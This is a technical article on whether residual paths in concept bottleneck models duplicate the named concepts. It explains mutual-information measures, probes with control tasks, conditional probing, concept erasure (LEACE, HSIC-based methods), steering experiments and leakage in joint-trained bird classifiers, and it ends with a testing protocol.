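# Do hidden states repeat what a concept bottleneck already says?

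## When a hidden state repeats a bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts a set of properties that people have names for, then computes its answer from those predictions. A network for identifying birds might predict wing colour, beak shape and size before it predicts the species. An ordinary network goes from photograph to species through layers of unlabelled numbers, so the user gets an answer without stated reasons. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older idea under this name and showed that such networks could come close to ordinary ones in accuracy.

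Many later designs also pass information through a second, unlabelled route that bypasses the named properties. That route may carry wing colour too. If it does, the model holds wing colour in two places, and a user can see and change only one.

### The parts of a bird classifier

The bird data that Koh and colleagues used make a convenient running example. The dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as "black wings".

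The *backbone*, the main body of the network, turns a photograph X into a *hidden state* H, a vector of continuous numbers. A *concept head* takes H and computes a score for each attribute. For one attribute, black wings, let C be the true value and Ĉ the head's score. If the head rounds every score to 0 or 1, the layer of scores is a *discrete bottleneck*, which allows only finitely many values. The rounding matters because a continuous score can carry information beyond its own concept, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues. An output layer then computes the species, whose true value is Y.

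Koh and colleagues write the strict design as f(g(x)), where g computes the concepts from the photograph and f computes the answer from the concepts alone. A *residual path* R gives the output layer a second input, some function of the hidden state that bypasses the named concepts. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) write this version as f(g(x), r(x)) in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*. The residual path can take forms other than an extra vector of numbers. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, fit six published architectures into this scheme. In one, the residual path is a single number added to the concept-based result, and in another it selects which logical rule the model applies to the concepts.

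### What people do with the bottleneck

The simplest way to use a bottleneck is to read it. In Koh and colleagues' opening example, a radiologist wants to know why a model graded a knee X-ray as severe arthritis, and whether the space between the joints affected the grade. A bottleneck gives her a list of findings. But if R carries the same findings, the list can describe the knee correctly and still give the wrong reason for the grade, because the output layer may have used R instead.

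A user can also fix mistakes. Someone who cannot tell 200 bird species apart can usually see what colour a wing is. A *correction* replaces the predicted concept with its true value, and the output layer then recomputes the answer. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Those models had no residual path. In models that have one, a correction usually leaves it unchanged. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), for example, the side channel keeps its predicted value when a user changes a concept. If R still contains the mistaken wing colour, the output layer receives conflicting information about that colour.

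*Steering* goes further and sets a concept to any chosen value, true or not. For example, setting the bone spur concept to "absent" tests whether the model would still predict severe arthritis without it. If the prediction does not change, the experiment cannot show whether the bone spur played no part in it or influenced it through the copy in R.

In 2020, Koh and colleagues proposed a side channel as future work but warned that it would prevent clean changes to a single concept, since the direct connection might implicitly use that concept as well. Their comparison also includes the limiting case, a network that predicts the concepts on a side branch and computes the species without them, so that changing a concept doesn't affect the predicted species. That network had the lowest error on the birds, 16.2%, against 19.9% for the best bottleneck, so accuracy alone gives a designer little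 reason to route everything through the concepts.

### Why designers add a residual path anyway

A strict bottleneck can predict only as well as its list of concepts allows. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of an animal classifier whose list leaves out scales, which will do badly on reptiles. An *incomplete concept set* lacks something needed to predict the output. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are normally incomplete outside benchmark data, because labels cost money and it is hard to foresee which properties a future task will require.

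The bird data suggest how much accuracy a strict bottleneck can lose when its concepts are incomplete. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) treat the full set of 112 attributes as complete, because together they determine the species, and keep 22 for an incomplete version. With those 22, a strict bottleneck in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments named the right species 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 unnamed units beside the same 22 attributes, trained with an extra loss on corrected concepts, reached 73.3%. Even with all 22 attributes corrected, the strict model was less accurate than the larger one after several corrections, so errors by the concept head do not account for the whole difference.

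Zabounidis and colleagues use an example in which the information a model lacks can be counted exactly. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. A model given only the superclass can pick the right class one time in five, compared with one in a hundred by chance. To do better, it needs to know only which of the five classes is correct. A residual path with hundreds of continuous units has room for that information and the superclass, and an ordinary training loss does nothing to prevent it from also carrying the superclass.

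### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory gives "carries the same thing" a precise meaning. *Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine a value. For a variable C, it is the sum of −p(c) log₂ p(c) over the possible values c. If C is whether a bird has black wings, its entropy is 1 bit when half the birds have them. When one in ten does, it is 0.47 bits, because guessing "no" is usually right.

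The *mutual information* I(R;C) is how much learning R reduces uncertainty about C. It equals the entropy of C minus the entropy of C given R, and it is zero if and only if R and C are independent. Zabounidis and colleagues stress this property because correlation lacks it. Correlation measures only linear relations, so two variables can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. The *conditional mutual information* I(R;C|Ĉ) is how much R reveals about C to someone who already knows Ĉ.

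The classes in CIFAR-100 are all the same size, so the class label has an entropy of 6.64 bits. The superclass provides 4.32 of those bits, and a residual path has to provide the other 2.32.

### The layer below the head must contain the concept

Suppose the head computes Ĉ from H and from nothing else. Then

I(H;C) ≥ I(Ĉ;C).

Anyone who has H can run the head on it to obtain Ĉ, so any guess about wing colour that can be made from Ĉ can also be made from H. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which states that processing can lose information but never create it. If half the birds have black wings and the head is right nine times in ten for either colour, Ĉ carries 0.53 bits about wing colour, and H must carry at least as much.

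In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the theorem to BERT, an early language model, and to the common practice of training a *probe*, a small model that predicts some property from a hidden state. They showed that the gap between the two sides of such an inequality is a mutual information. For the bird classifier, the gap is I(H;C|Ĉ), the information the hidden state gives about the wing beyond what the score gives. They also showed that BERT's hidden states contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. Similarly, the photograph contains at least as much information about the wing as H does.

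So a researcher who probes H and finds wing colour has learned nothing new, because the head could not output wing colour unless H contained it. It also isn't surprising if a very simple probe works. Information in a representation can be hard to extract, which is why Pimentel and colleagues call for a better definition of "ease of extraction", but here the head already extracts wing colour. If the head is linear, a linear probe can do the same.

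For the residual path, the theorem gives only an upper bound. The network also computes R from H, so I(R;C) can take any value from zero to at most I(H;C). The residual path must repeat the concept in two situations. The first is when the design sends the whole hidden state down the second route. Marcou and colleagues describe a published hybrid of this kind, in which a second predictor takes the original backbone representation and adds its result to the concept-based one. That predictor's input necessarily contains the concept, but whether its output does is an open question. The second is when the class label determines the concept. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the bird attributes by majority vote, so if most crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labelled as having them. Species then determines wing colour, so any residual path that can identify the species on its own must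 contain the wing colour.

### Three quantities for the residual path

"Does R repeat the concept?" runs together at least three questions, and each has its own measure.

I(R;C) is the concept information outside the bottleneck. It is the simplest measure of duplication as long as the head is accurate, but it doesn't measure whether the output layer uses the duplicated information.

**I(R;C|Ĉ)** is the information R adds about the concept once the score is known. It matters when the head makes mistakes. For example, the head may predict brown wings when the wings are black, while R still contains the evidence that they are black. If the head is perfect, R has nothing to add, so this quantity is zero however many copies of the concept R contains. A value near zero therefore doesn't show that R is free of the concept.

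**I(R;Y|C)** is the information about the output that R provides and the concept does not. Supplying this information is the legitimate purpose of a residual path. It cannot exceed I(X;Y|C), the information about the species that is in the photograph but missing from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga uses this upper bound as the formal test of completeness and calls a concept set complete when the bound is close to zero. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different condition, calling a set incomplete when any uncertainty about Y remains once C is known.

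An experiment by Debot and Marra shows why it helps to distinguish these. The task was to add two handwritten digits, with the digits themselves as concepts. The digits determine the sum, so I(R;Y|C) is zero and a residual path can add nothing about the sum once the digits are known. Models trained only for accuracy still relied heavily on this path, even when their output layer was flexible enough to compute the sum from the concepts. R must therefore have carried information about the digits, either repeating what the concept head reported or correcting its errors.

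Debot and Marra also identify a less obvious reason for duplication, which is that a linear output layer cannot compute every function of its inputs. For example, no weighted sum of two concepts can compute whether they differ. A residual path can supply the combinations "first but not second" and "second but not first", which the linear layer only has to add. In this case the model needs R even though the concepts are complete, because R re-expresses them in a form the output layer can use.

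Subtracting the second quantity from the first does not measure the overlap between R and Ĉ, because the difference can be negative. For example, say black wings are present with probability one half, the head errs at random one time in ten, and R is a single flag that is 1 when the head has erred. The flag alone gives no information about wing colour, but the flag and the score together determine it, since one can flip the score whenever the flag is 1. So I(R;C) is 0 and I(R;C|Ĉ) is 0.47 bits, which makes the difference −0.47 bits. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, trace such negative values to a measure that mixes up redundancy, where two sources carry the same information, with synergy, where they are informative only in combination.

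### Two bits and three residuals

Synergy is the difficult case for editing, as an example with two bits shows. Let A and B be independent fair bits. Only A is a named concept, and the correct output Y is the pair (A,B). The head reports A without error, and the output layer receives that report and R. R could be B alone, the pair (A,B), or A xor B, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree.

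All three choices of R allow perfect accuracy. With R = B, the output layer combines the reported A with R. With R = (A,B), it can copy R. With R = A xor B, R records whether B matches the reported A, so the output layer can recover B from the two.

In the third column of the table, the head errs at random one time in ten, but R is still built from the true bits. In the last column, both bits are 1, and a user steers the reported A to 0 but leaves R unchanged.

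| Residual R | Bits R carries about A | Bits R adds about A when the head errs one time in ten | Bits R carries about Y beyond A | Output after steering A from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0,1) |
| (A,B) | 1 | 0.47 | 1 | (0,1) or (1,1), depending on the output layer |
| A xor B | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0,0) |

The first residual behaves as one would hope. A changes, B stays.

With the second, the output layer can take A from the bottleneck or from R. The two agree on every training example, so the training loss is the same either way. The trained model may ignore the bottleneck completely, or it may ignore the copy, in which case the duplication is harmless. Mutual information between R and A can't distinguish these cases, because it measures how much information R contains about A, not whether the output layer uses it. More generally, Espinosa Zarlenga notes that no property of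 the representations alone guarantees that corrections will work, because that also depends on the output layer. Debot and Marra conclude that separating R from the concepts is neither necessary nor sufficient for an interpretable model. An output layer that ignores R relies on the concepts whatever R contains, and a perfectly separated R, such as B here, still feeds unlabelled information into the answer.

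The third residual, R = A xor B, is a fair coin flip that reveals nothing about A when taken alone, so it passes any test of independence. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) calls the xor gate a classical example of synergy. But the output layer uses A to decode R. R = 0 means that A and B are equal, so when the user steers A from 1 to 0 and R stays at 0, the output layer decodes B as 0 too. The edit therefore flips the unnamed bit along with the named one, even though R is independent of A.

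Something similar could happen in CIFAR-100 without a contrived setup. Suppose the concept is the superclass and R is the class's position within it, from one to five. This position is independent of the superclass. If we steer the superclass from fish to flowers, the model names the flower in the same position as the original fish.

A correction changes the output only when the head was wrong. Suppose the head misreports A. If the backbone mixed B with the *true* A, the wrong report makes both output bits wrong, and correcting it fixes both. If the backbone mixed B with the *reported* A, the two errors cancel when the output layer decodes B, so only A is wrong. Correcting A then removes only one of those errors, so A comes out right but B comes out wrong.

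Verghese and colleagues build their central proof on this second arrangement. The output is the named bit plus b times the unnamed one, with b greater than 1, and the head errs with probability p. Supplying the true concept raises the expected squared error from p to b²p. With b = 3 and p = 0.1, the error rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and the increase has no upper limit because b can be arbitrarily large. The correction leaves the share of wrong answers unchanged but moves the mistake from the named bit to the unnamed one, which has more weight. The residual in this construction is independent of both the true concept and the reported one. The example is built by hand, so it doesn't show how often training produces such a residual, but it does show that independence doesn't guarantee that correcting a concept will reduce the error.

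Marcou and colleagues doubt that the residual R should be independent of the concepts C. Suppose a list of bird attributes includes breast colour but omits the colour of the underparts, which tends to go with it. The residual path may well pick up the missing attribute. When a user corrects the breast colour, the model's estimate of the underparts should change too, but it cannot if R is independent of the concepts or frozen during the correction. Marcou and colleagues' model learns how concepts and residual units vary together and uses this to update R after each correction. They want R to be related to the concepts without merely repeating them, so I(R;C) should be somewhat above zero and R should change when the user changes C.

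## How to test whether both carry the same information

To test whether R repeats a concept in a particular trained model, a researcher has to estimate the quantities above by fitting further models to the numbers the network produces, because the exact distribution of R, C and Ĉ is unknown. The easier tests show only what R contains. To find out whether the output layer uses a second copy of wing colour, the researcher has to remove or change that copy and see whether the output changes.

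### Training a probe on R

The easiest test is to freeze the bird classifier, record R for every photograph, and train a probe to predict black wings from R. If the probe does well on new photographs, R contains information about wing colour. But a flexible probe may compute much of the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that as long as a representation preserves its input, a large enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

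"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" introduces the *control task* to measure how well a probe can memorise. The paper studies ELMo, a language model from 2018, using part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags. In the control version, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise the tag for each word. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

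A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Accuracy on the real tags alone barely distinguishes the two probes. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help.

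For the birds, one could invent an attribute, give each of the 200 species a random yes or no, and train the same probe on it. Koh and colleagues' majority vote made wing colour a fixed property of each species, so the real attribute is also a list of 200 answers. If the probe does equally well on both, R probably identifies the species, and the probe infers wing colour from that. R still carries the wing colour information, but there is no sign that the network represents wing colour separately from species. Testing the probe on species left out of its training can help tell these cases apart, because it can do no better than chance on their random attribute but may still detect black wings.

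Pimentel and colleagues object that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task quite unlike natural language. In such a task, "love" would always be a noun or always be a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity gave the wrong ranking. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode a random task. An R that identifies species would violate that assumption.

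A control works better when it targets the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. All 50 probes trained on the real labels beat the control. With LLaMA 3.1 8B the average margin was 0.284, and with Qwen 2.5 7B it was 0.263. The equivalent for birds would shuffle wing labels among photographs of one species, which requires a separate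 label for each photograph rather than the majority-vote labels.

### Usable information

A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because a different kind of probe might have found it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what the reader can compute. In their example, an intercepted coded message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decode it, but it is worthless to a reader who cannot break the code.

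To define *usable information*, first choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear ones. Each predictor f takes R and gives a probability to every value of C. Then

H_V(C|R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[R](C) that any f in V achieves,

I_V(R→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|R),

where H_V(C) is the lowest loss for predictors that ignore R. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family it is roughly what a probing experiment estimates: how much the best probe of that kind improves on a constant guess.

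Computation can create usable information, as decoding the message does, so the previous section's bound, I(R;C) ≤ I(H;C), doesn't apply to usable information. A linear probe may be able to read wing colour from a residual path even if it can't read it from the hidden state. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can have high mutual information with a label but low usable information if it encodes the label in a highly nonlinear form.

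Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) argue in *LEACE* that if no predictor in a family of probes can beat a constant guess, the model cannot use the concept either, provided the family is expressive enough relative to the model. The probes should therefore be at least as flexible as the layers that read R. A practical compromise is to report a linear probe and a small neural network side by side. Very large families overfit. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that shrinks with more data and grows with the complexity of the family.

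### What R adds to the bottleneck

Suppose R contains wing colour only for the photographs that the concept head gets wrong. A probe on the bottleneck would easily beat a probe on R overall, even though R has exactly the information the bottleneck lacks. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem for language models in *Conditional probing*. Their fix is to train one probe on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros and a second on the baseline joined to the representation, then measure how much better the second scores. With the bottleneck as the baseline and log loss as the score, the difference estimates I_V(R→C|Ĉ), the usable information that R adds.

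Conditioning on a baseline instead of subtracting its score can change the conclusions. Earlier work had found more grammatical information in ELMo's first contextual layer than in its second. For coarse parts of speech, subtracting the score of a probe on ELMo's context-free word vectors gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. When Hewitt and colleagues conditioned on those word vectors instead, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. In RoBERTa, the part-of-speech information that faded in the deeper layers was only the part that the word vectors already supplied. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the trend across layers.

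Testing for duplication requires a score for R alone as well as conditional probing, because a perfect copy adds nothing to an accurate bottleneck. For example, if a concept is true of half the birds, a constant guess has a loss of 1 bit per photograph. If a probe on the bottleneck reduces the loss to 0.30 bits, a probe on R to 0.25, and a probe on both to 0.10, then the bottleneck alone gives 0.70 bits about the concept, R alone gives 0.75, and the two together give 0.90. R therefore adds 0.20 bits to the bottleneck. The separate amounts sum to 1.45 bits, which is 0.55 more than the joint amount.

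It is tempting to call those 0.55 bits the duplicated information, but they are *redundancy* minus *synergy*. Redundancy is what either source gives by itself, and synergy is what only the two together give, like the score and the error flag in the previous section. Each source's own total consists of the redundant part plus a part unique to that source. The joint total contains the redundant part once, both unique parts, and the synergy. Adding the separate totals and subtracting the joint one therefore leaves redundancy minus synergy, and different splits fit the same three measurements:

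| Split | Redundant | Only in the bottleneck | Only in R | Synergy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least synergy possible | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Most synergy possible | 0.70 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The bottleneck carries only 0.70 bits, so redundancy in this example lies between 0.55 and 0.70 bits, which is a fairly useful range. If the difference between redundancy and synergy had been zero, the result would have been much less useful, because it could mean that both are zero or that both are, say, 0.3 bits. Getting a single figure requires a more specific definition of redundancy, and researchers have proposed several.

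The split also assumes that the probes find all the information, but linear probes can miss synergy completely. In the flag example, a weighted sum of the score and the flag cannot reverse the score when the flag is 1, so R would appear to add nothing under a linear conditional probe. He, Li and colleagues (2026) run into the same limit in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* when they give a probe both an image representation and a second label. Their linear version has to use the same direction for both values of the label, and only a neural network can model how the representation and the label interact.

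### Correlated concepts and the encoding probe

Birds with black wings often have black backs, so a probe for wing colour may be detecting back colour, and conditioning on the wing score doesn't rule this out. To deal with such correlations, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, use an *encoding probe*, which reverses the usual direction and predicts the hidden state from a set of labelled features. They remove one group of features, fit the probe again, and measure how much the unexplained variance in the hidden state increases. If back colour accounts for everything that wing colour seemed to explain, removing wing colour while keeping back colour doesn't increase the unexplained variance.

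The experiment covered BERT and three versions of wav2vec2, a speech model: the original, one tuned to transcribe speech and one tuned to recognise speakers. The probe was a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and its inputs described acoustics, speech sounds, speaker, syntax and words. The data came from 100 hours of audiobooks, with about 230,000 examples for speech and 180,000 for text.

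An ordinary probe on the original wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. In the encoding probe, however, removing the speaker feature worsened reconstruction less than removing either the acoustics or the speech sounds, so the higher accuracy for speakers did not mean that the model mostly represents them. By contrast, in the upper layers of the speaker-tuned model, removing the speaker feature left nearly all the variance unexplained. Speech sounds contributed almost nothing there, although an ordinary probe could still detect them. Shen and colleagues also found that removing syntax made reconstruction worse even with word features present, so syntax was not just a by-product of word identity. An ordinary probe could not have established this.

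For a bird classifier, the encoding probe would predict R from all 112 attributes, with and without wing colour. Its scores depend on how many numbers describe each feature and how much detail they capture, so rankings between features are uncertain. The variance a concept explains is also a poor guide to its influence, because the concept may lie along a direction in R that has little variance but a very large weight in the output layer.

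### Erasing the concept from R

None of the tests so far involves the output layer, so they can't show whether it uses the copy of the concept in R. This was the open question in the two-bit example with R = (A,B). One can test this by deleting the concept from R, leaving the bottleneck unchanged, and rerunning the same output layer.

*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure) is a standard tool for the deletion. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear predictor of the concept can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the concept. For black wings, the average R of black-winged birds must equal the average R of the others. LEACE rescales R so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, removes the directions that correlate with the concept (at most one for a yes-or-no concept), and undoes the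 rescaling. Among linear edits that equalise the averages, LEACE changes R the least in mean squared distance.

Almost any damage to a network makes it perform worse, so the comparison must include a control that removes the same number of random directions. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. In Pythia 12B, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, compared with 0.63 for the control. An older method called SAL raised LLaMA's loss to 3.24, which they attribute to damage to other useful features. Using SAL alone would therefore have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

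They also erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time. BERT's word predictions lost the most accuracy when it was erased from layer 11, but linear probes predicted part of speech best from earlier layers. So a probe's score is a poor guide to where a model relies on a concept.

He and colleagues measured two weaknesses of erasure. The first is that linear erasure leaves nonlinear traces. They used LEACE to erase attributes in four image models, testing 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of labelled face photographs. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear probe scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees. A small neural network tested on new photographs scored between 0.863 and 0.903. If the output layer is also nonlinear, it may be able to use what remains, so an unchanged output proves little.

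The second weakness is that erasing a concept can also remove information about the answer when the two are related. He and colleagues studied 19,237 chest X-rays in which the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to erase was a chest tube, a common treatment for one. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. After LEACE erased the tube concept, the AUROC of a newly trained linear classifier for the collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731. A variant that removed only the differences within each diagnosis group kept it at 0.865. He and colleagues prove that when the concept and the answer are associated, equalising the overall averages must either destroy the linear signal for the answer or leave some linear trace of the concept among cases with the same answer.

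Wing colour and species are related in the same way, so if accuracy falls after erasure, part of the fall may come from losing information about species. The variant doesn't help if the labels are fixed by species, because wing colour then never varies within a species and the variant has nothing to remove.

### Nonlinear erasure and the Hilbert-Schmidt criterion

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, try to remove the nonlinear traces as well. They train an encoder that turns a representation into a vector Z, and a decoder that rebuilds the original from Z and the concept's true value, C. Since the decoder receives C separately, Z does not need to contain the concept. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on any dependence between Z and C.

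The penalty is the *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion*, or HSIC, which compares similarities. Take two random examples. A function k measures how alike their vectors are, for instance exp(−‖z−z′‖²/τ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. A second function l does the same for their concept values. With (z,c), (z′,c′) and (z″,c″) as three independent examples,

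HSIC(Z,C) = E[k(z,z′) l(c,c′)] + E[k(z,z′)] E[l(c,c′)] − 2 E[k(z,z′) l(c,c″)].

If Z and C are independent, similarity in one does not predict similarity in the other. Each of the first two terms then equals the average of k times the average of l, and the third subtracts that product twice, so HSIC is zero. For suitable choices of k and l, including the Gaussian form above, HSIC is zero only if Z and C are independent.

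Values above zero are harder to interpret, because HSIC does not measure information in bits. Dividing Z by a large number loses no information, since the division can be reversed, but it makes all the vectors similar, so HSIC drops towards zero. Simai and colleagues use this to construct two cases with equal HSIC and different mutual information. A network could therefore reduce an HSIC penalty just by shrinking its vectors, unless the width τ adjusts to their scale.

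One experiment used short biographies encoded by BERT, with profession as the task and gender as the concept to remove. The method reduced a gender classifier's accuracy to about 56%, roughly chance, and kept profession accuracy at about 74%. The strongest competing method kept profession accuracy at about 61% for the same level of erasure. With LLaMA-3.2-1B, profession accuracy was about 81%, but the gender classifier still reached about 63%.

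The theory guarantees complete erasure only if reconstruction is perfect and Z and C are exactly independent, and ordinary training may achieve neither. It also assumes that everything else in the input is independent of the concept, which is not true of birds. In a simulation, as another factor became more dependent on the concept, the concept stayed hidden but the model still lost more of that factor. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information.

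### Changing one copy at a time

The most direct test is to change the concept in either the bottleneck or R and leave it unchanged in the other. The bottleneck is easy to change because the concept has its own score there. Changing the copy in R takes a tool such as Simai and colleagues' decoder, which can rebuild R with "not black" in place of "black". Because rebuilding introduces errors, in their experiments on generated text Simai and colleagues rebuilt the vector once for each value of the concept and added only the difference between the two versions to the original. At the lowest strength they report, this reduced a toxicity score for text by Qwen2.5-7B from 0.163 to 0.074.

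Suppose a model with a linear output layer classifies a photograph of a crow. Changing black wings to "not black" only in the bottleneck lowers the log-odds of "crow" by 1, and changing only the copy in R lowers them by 3. Changing both lowers them by 4, so a user who edits the bottleneck gets a quarter of the full effect. If changing the copy in R has no effect, the duplication is harmless for editing. With a nonlinear output layer, the two separate effects may not add up to the effect of changing both, so one should measure that too.

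These edits create inputs that the output layer never received in training, such as a bottleneck that marks black wings as absent paired with an R that still encodes them. Some of the response may come from this unusual combination. Correcting the concept head's real mistakes gives more natural inputs and is worth testing separately, but there are fewer such cases.

An edit may also change more than its target. Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) with 382,459 artificial English sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained *sparse autoencoders* on the hidden states. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a longer, mostly zero vector in which each entry, or feature, is meant to stand for one concept. By standard measures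 this worked well. Most features predicted only one concept, although each concept was usually spread over several features.

The researchers then found the feature that correlated best with each concept value and set it to five times its largest value in the training data. They used a probe on the model's last layer to see which concepts had changed, then divided the effect on the target value by the summed effects on the values of all other concepts. Across models, autoencoder types and two levels of correlation between concepts, the average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. At 0.25, the combined side effects are four times as large as the intended effect. A few features had much higher ratios, up to 1.29.

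To test whether features interfere with each other, Mueller and colleagues steered two at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.98 and 1.00. The features did not interact, yet each one alone shifted several concepts. So evidence that R and the bottleneck occupy separate directions would not show that editing one leaves the other concepts unchanged. The study covers only four concepts in simple sentences and measures the outcome with a probe instead of the text the models would write, so the exact ratios may not carry over to other settings.

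### A protocol

The tests fit together as follows for one concept in a trained model.

1. Set aside separate data for fitting the probes, fitting the eraser and measuring the results. Keep related examples together, such as all X-rays of one patient. Use labels for individual examples if they exist.
2. Train probes on the bottleneck, on R and on both, once with linear probes and once with a small neural network. Add a control task aimed at the most likely shortcut. Report what R gives alone, what it adds to the bottleneck, and redundancy minus synergy, all in bits.
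3. If the concept is strongly correlated with others, fit an encoding probe with and without it.
4. Erase the concept from R, leave the bottleneck unchanged, and record the change in the output probabilities as well as in accuracy. A second copy can affect the probabilities without changing the top answer. Compare with random erasure of the same size, and train a fresh nonlinear probe on the erased R to see how much of the concept is left.
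5. Change the concept in the bottleneck, then in R, then in both, and compare the effects on the output. Do this even if the probes found nothing in R, since a residual like A xor B passes every probe for A. Measure the other concepts and any unnamed property of interest each time, because an edit can hit its target and still change something else.

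## Bird classifiers whose concept scores carry extra information

The models Koh and colleagues trained on the bird photographs have no residual path, but their attribute scores are continuous. A score of 0.96 for black wings would round to 1, but the output layer receives the unrounded score. The difference comes from the hidden state and has no label, so it can act as a small residual path inside the bottleneck. Researchers call information that travels this way *leakage*.

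A correction, which leaves a separate residual path unchanged, overwrites the concept and the extra information together in a leaking score.

### Three ways to train the bottleneck

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the concept head g and the output layer f.

*Independent training* fits g to predict the true attributes from photographs and, separately, fits f to predict the species from the true attributes. The two parts meet only at test time, when f receives g's predictions. *Sequential training* fits g in the same way, then fits f to g's predictions. *Joint training* fits both at once by minimising, for each photograph,

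L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ).

L_Y is the loss on the species, L_C is the loss on one attribute, and λ sets how much the attributes count. At λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network with 112 unlabelled numbers in one of its layers. With a very large λ, joint training approaches sequential training.

Under joint training, errors in predicting the species change the concept scores. Sequential training prevents this, but f can still learn to exploit any extra information in the scores. Independent training prevents both.

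The bird models used Inception-v3, a standard image network, for g and a single linear layer for f. The species error was 24.0% with independent training, 24.3% with sequential training and 19.9% with joint training at λ = 0.01. A network of the same shape trained without concepts had an error of 17.5%. The average attribute error was 3.4% with independent and sequential training and 3.1% with joint training. Joint training therefore raised species accuracy by about four points with little change in attribute error. The gain may have come from slightly better attribute predictions or from extra information in the scores, and these averages don't show which.

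Correcting the concept scores gave a hint that they carry extra information. In the sequential and joint bird models, f takes each score as log-odds, which have no finite value for "certainly true". To correct a score, Koh and colleagues therefore set it to the 95th percentile of that attribute's training scores if the attribute was present, and to the 5th if it was absent. Corrections worked best on the independent model and failed to improve the joint one. They suspected that the percentile rule was partly responsible. When they trained a joint model whose output layer takes probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the species error before any correction rose to 22.4%.

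### How a score can hold a second message

A hard score carries at most 1 bit, while a soft score stored as a 32-bit number could in principle carry 32. The bird classifier has 112 concept scores, so together they can carry at most 112 bits if they are hard and 3,584 if they are soft.

However, identifying one of 200 equally common species takes only 7.64 bits, so even 112 hard scores have more than enough capacity to encode the species in a code unrelated to the concepts' meanings. The ceiling on capacity is therefore weak protection by itself. Training g only on attribute labels matters more, because then nothing in training rewards g for putting such a code into the rounded values.

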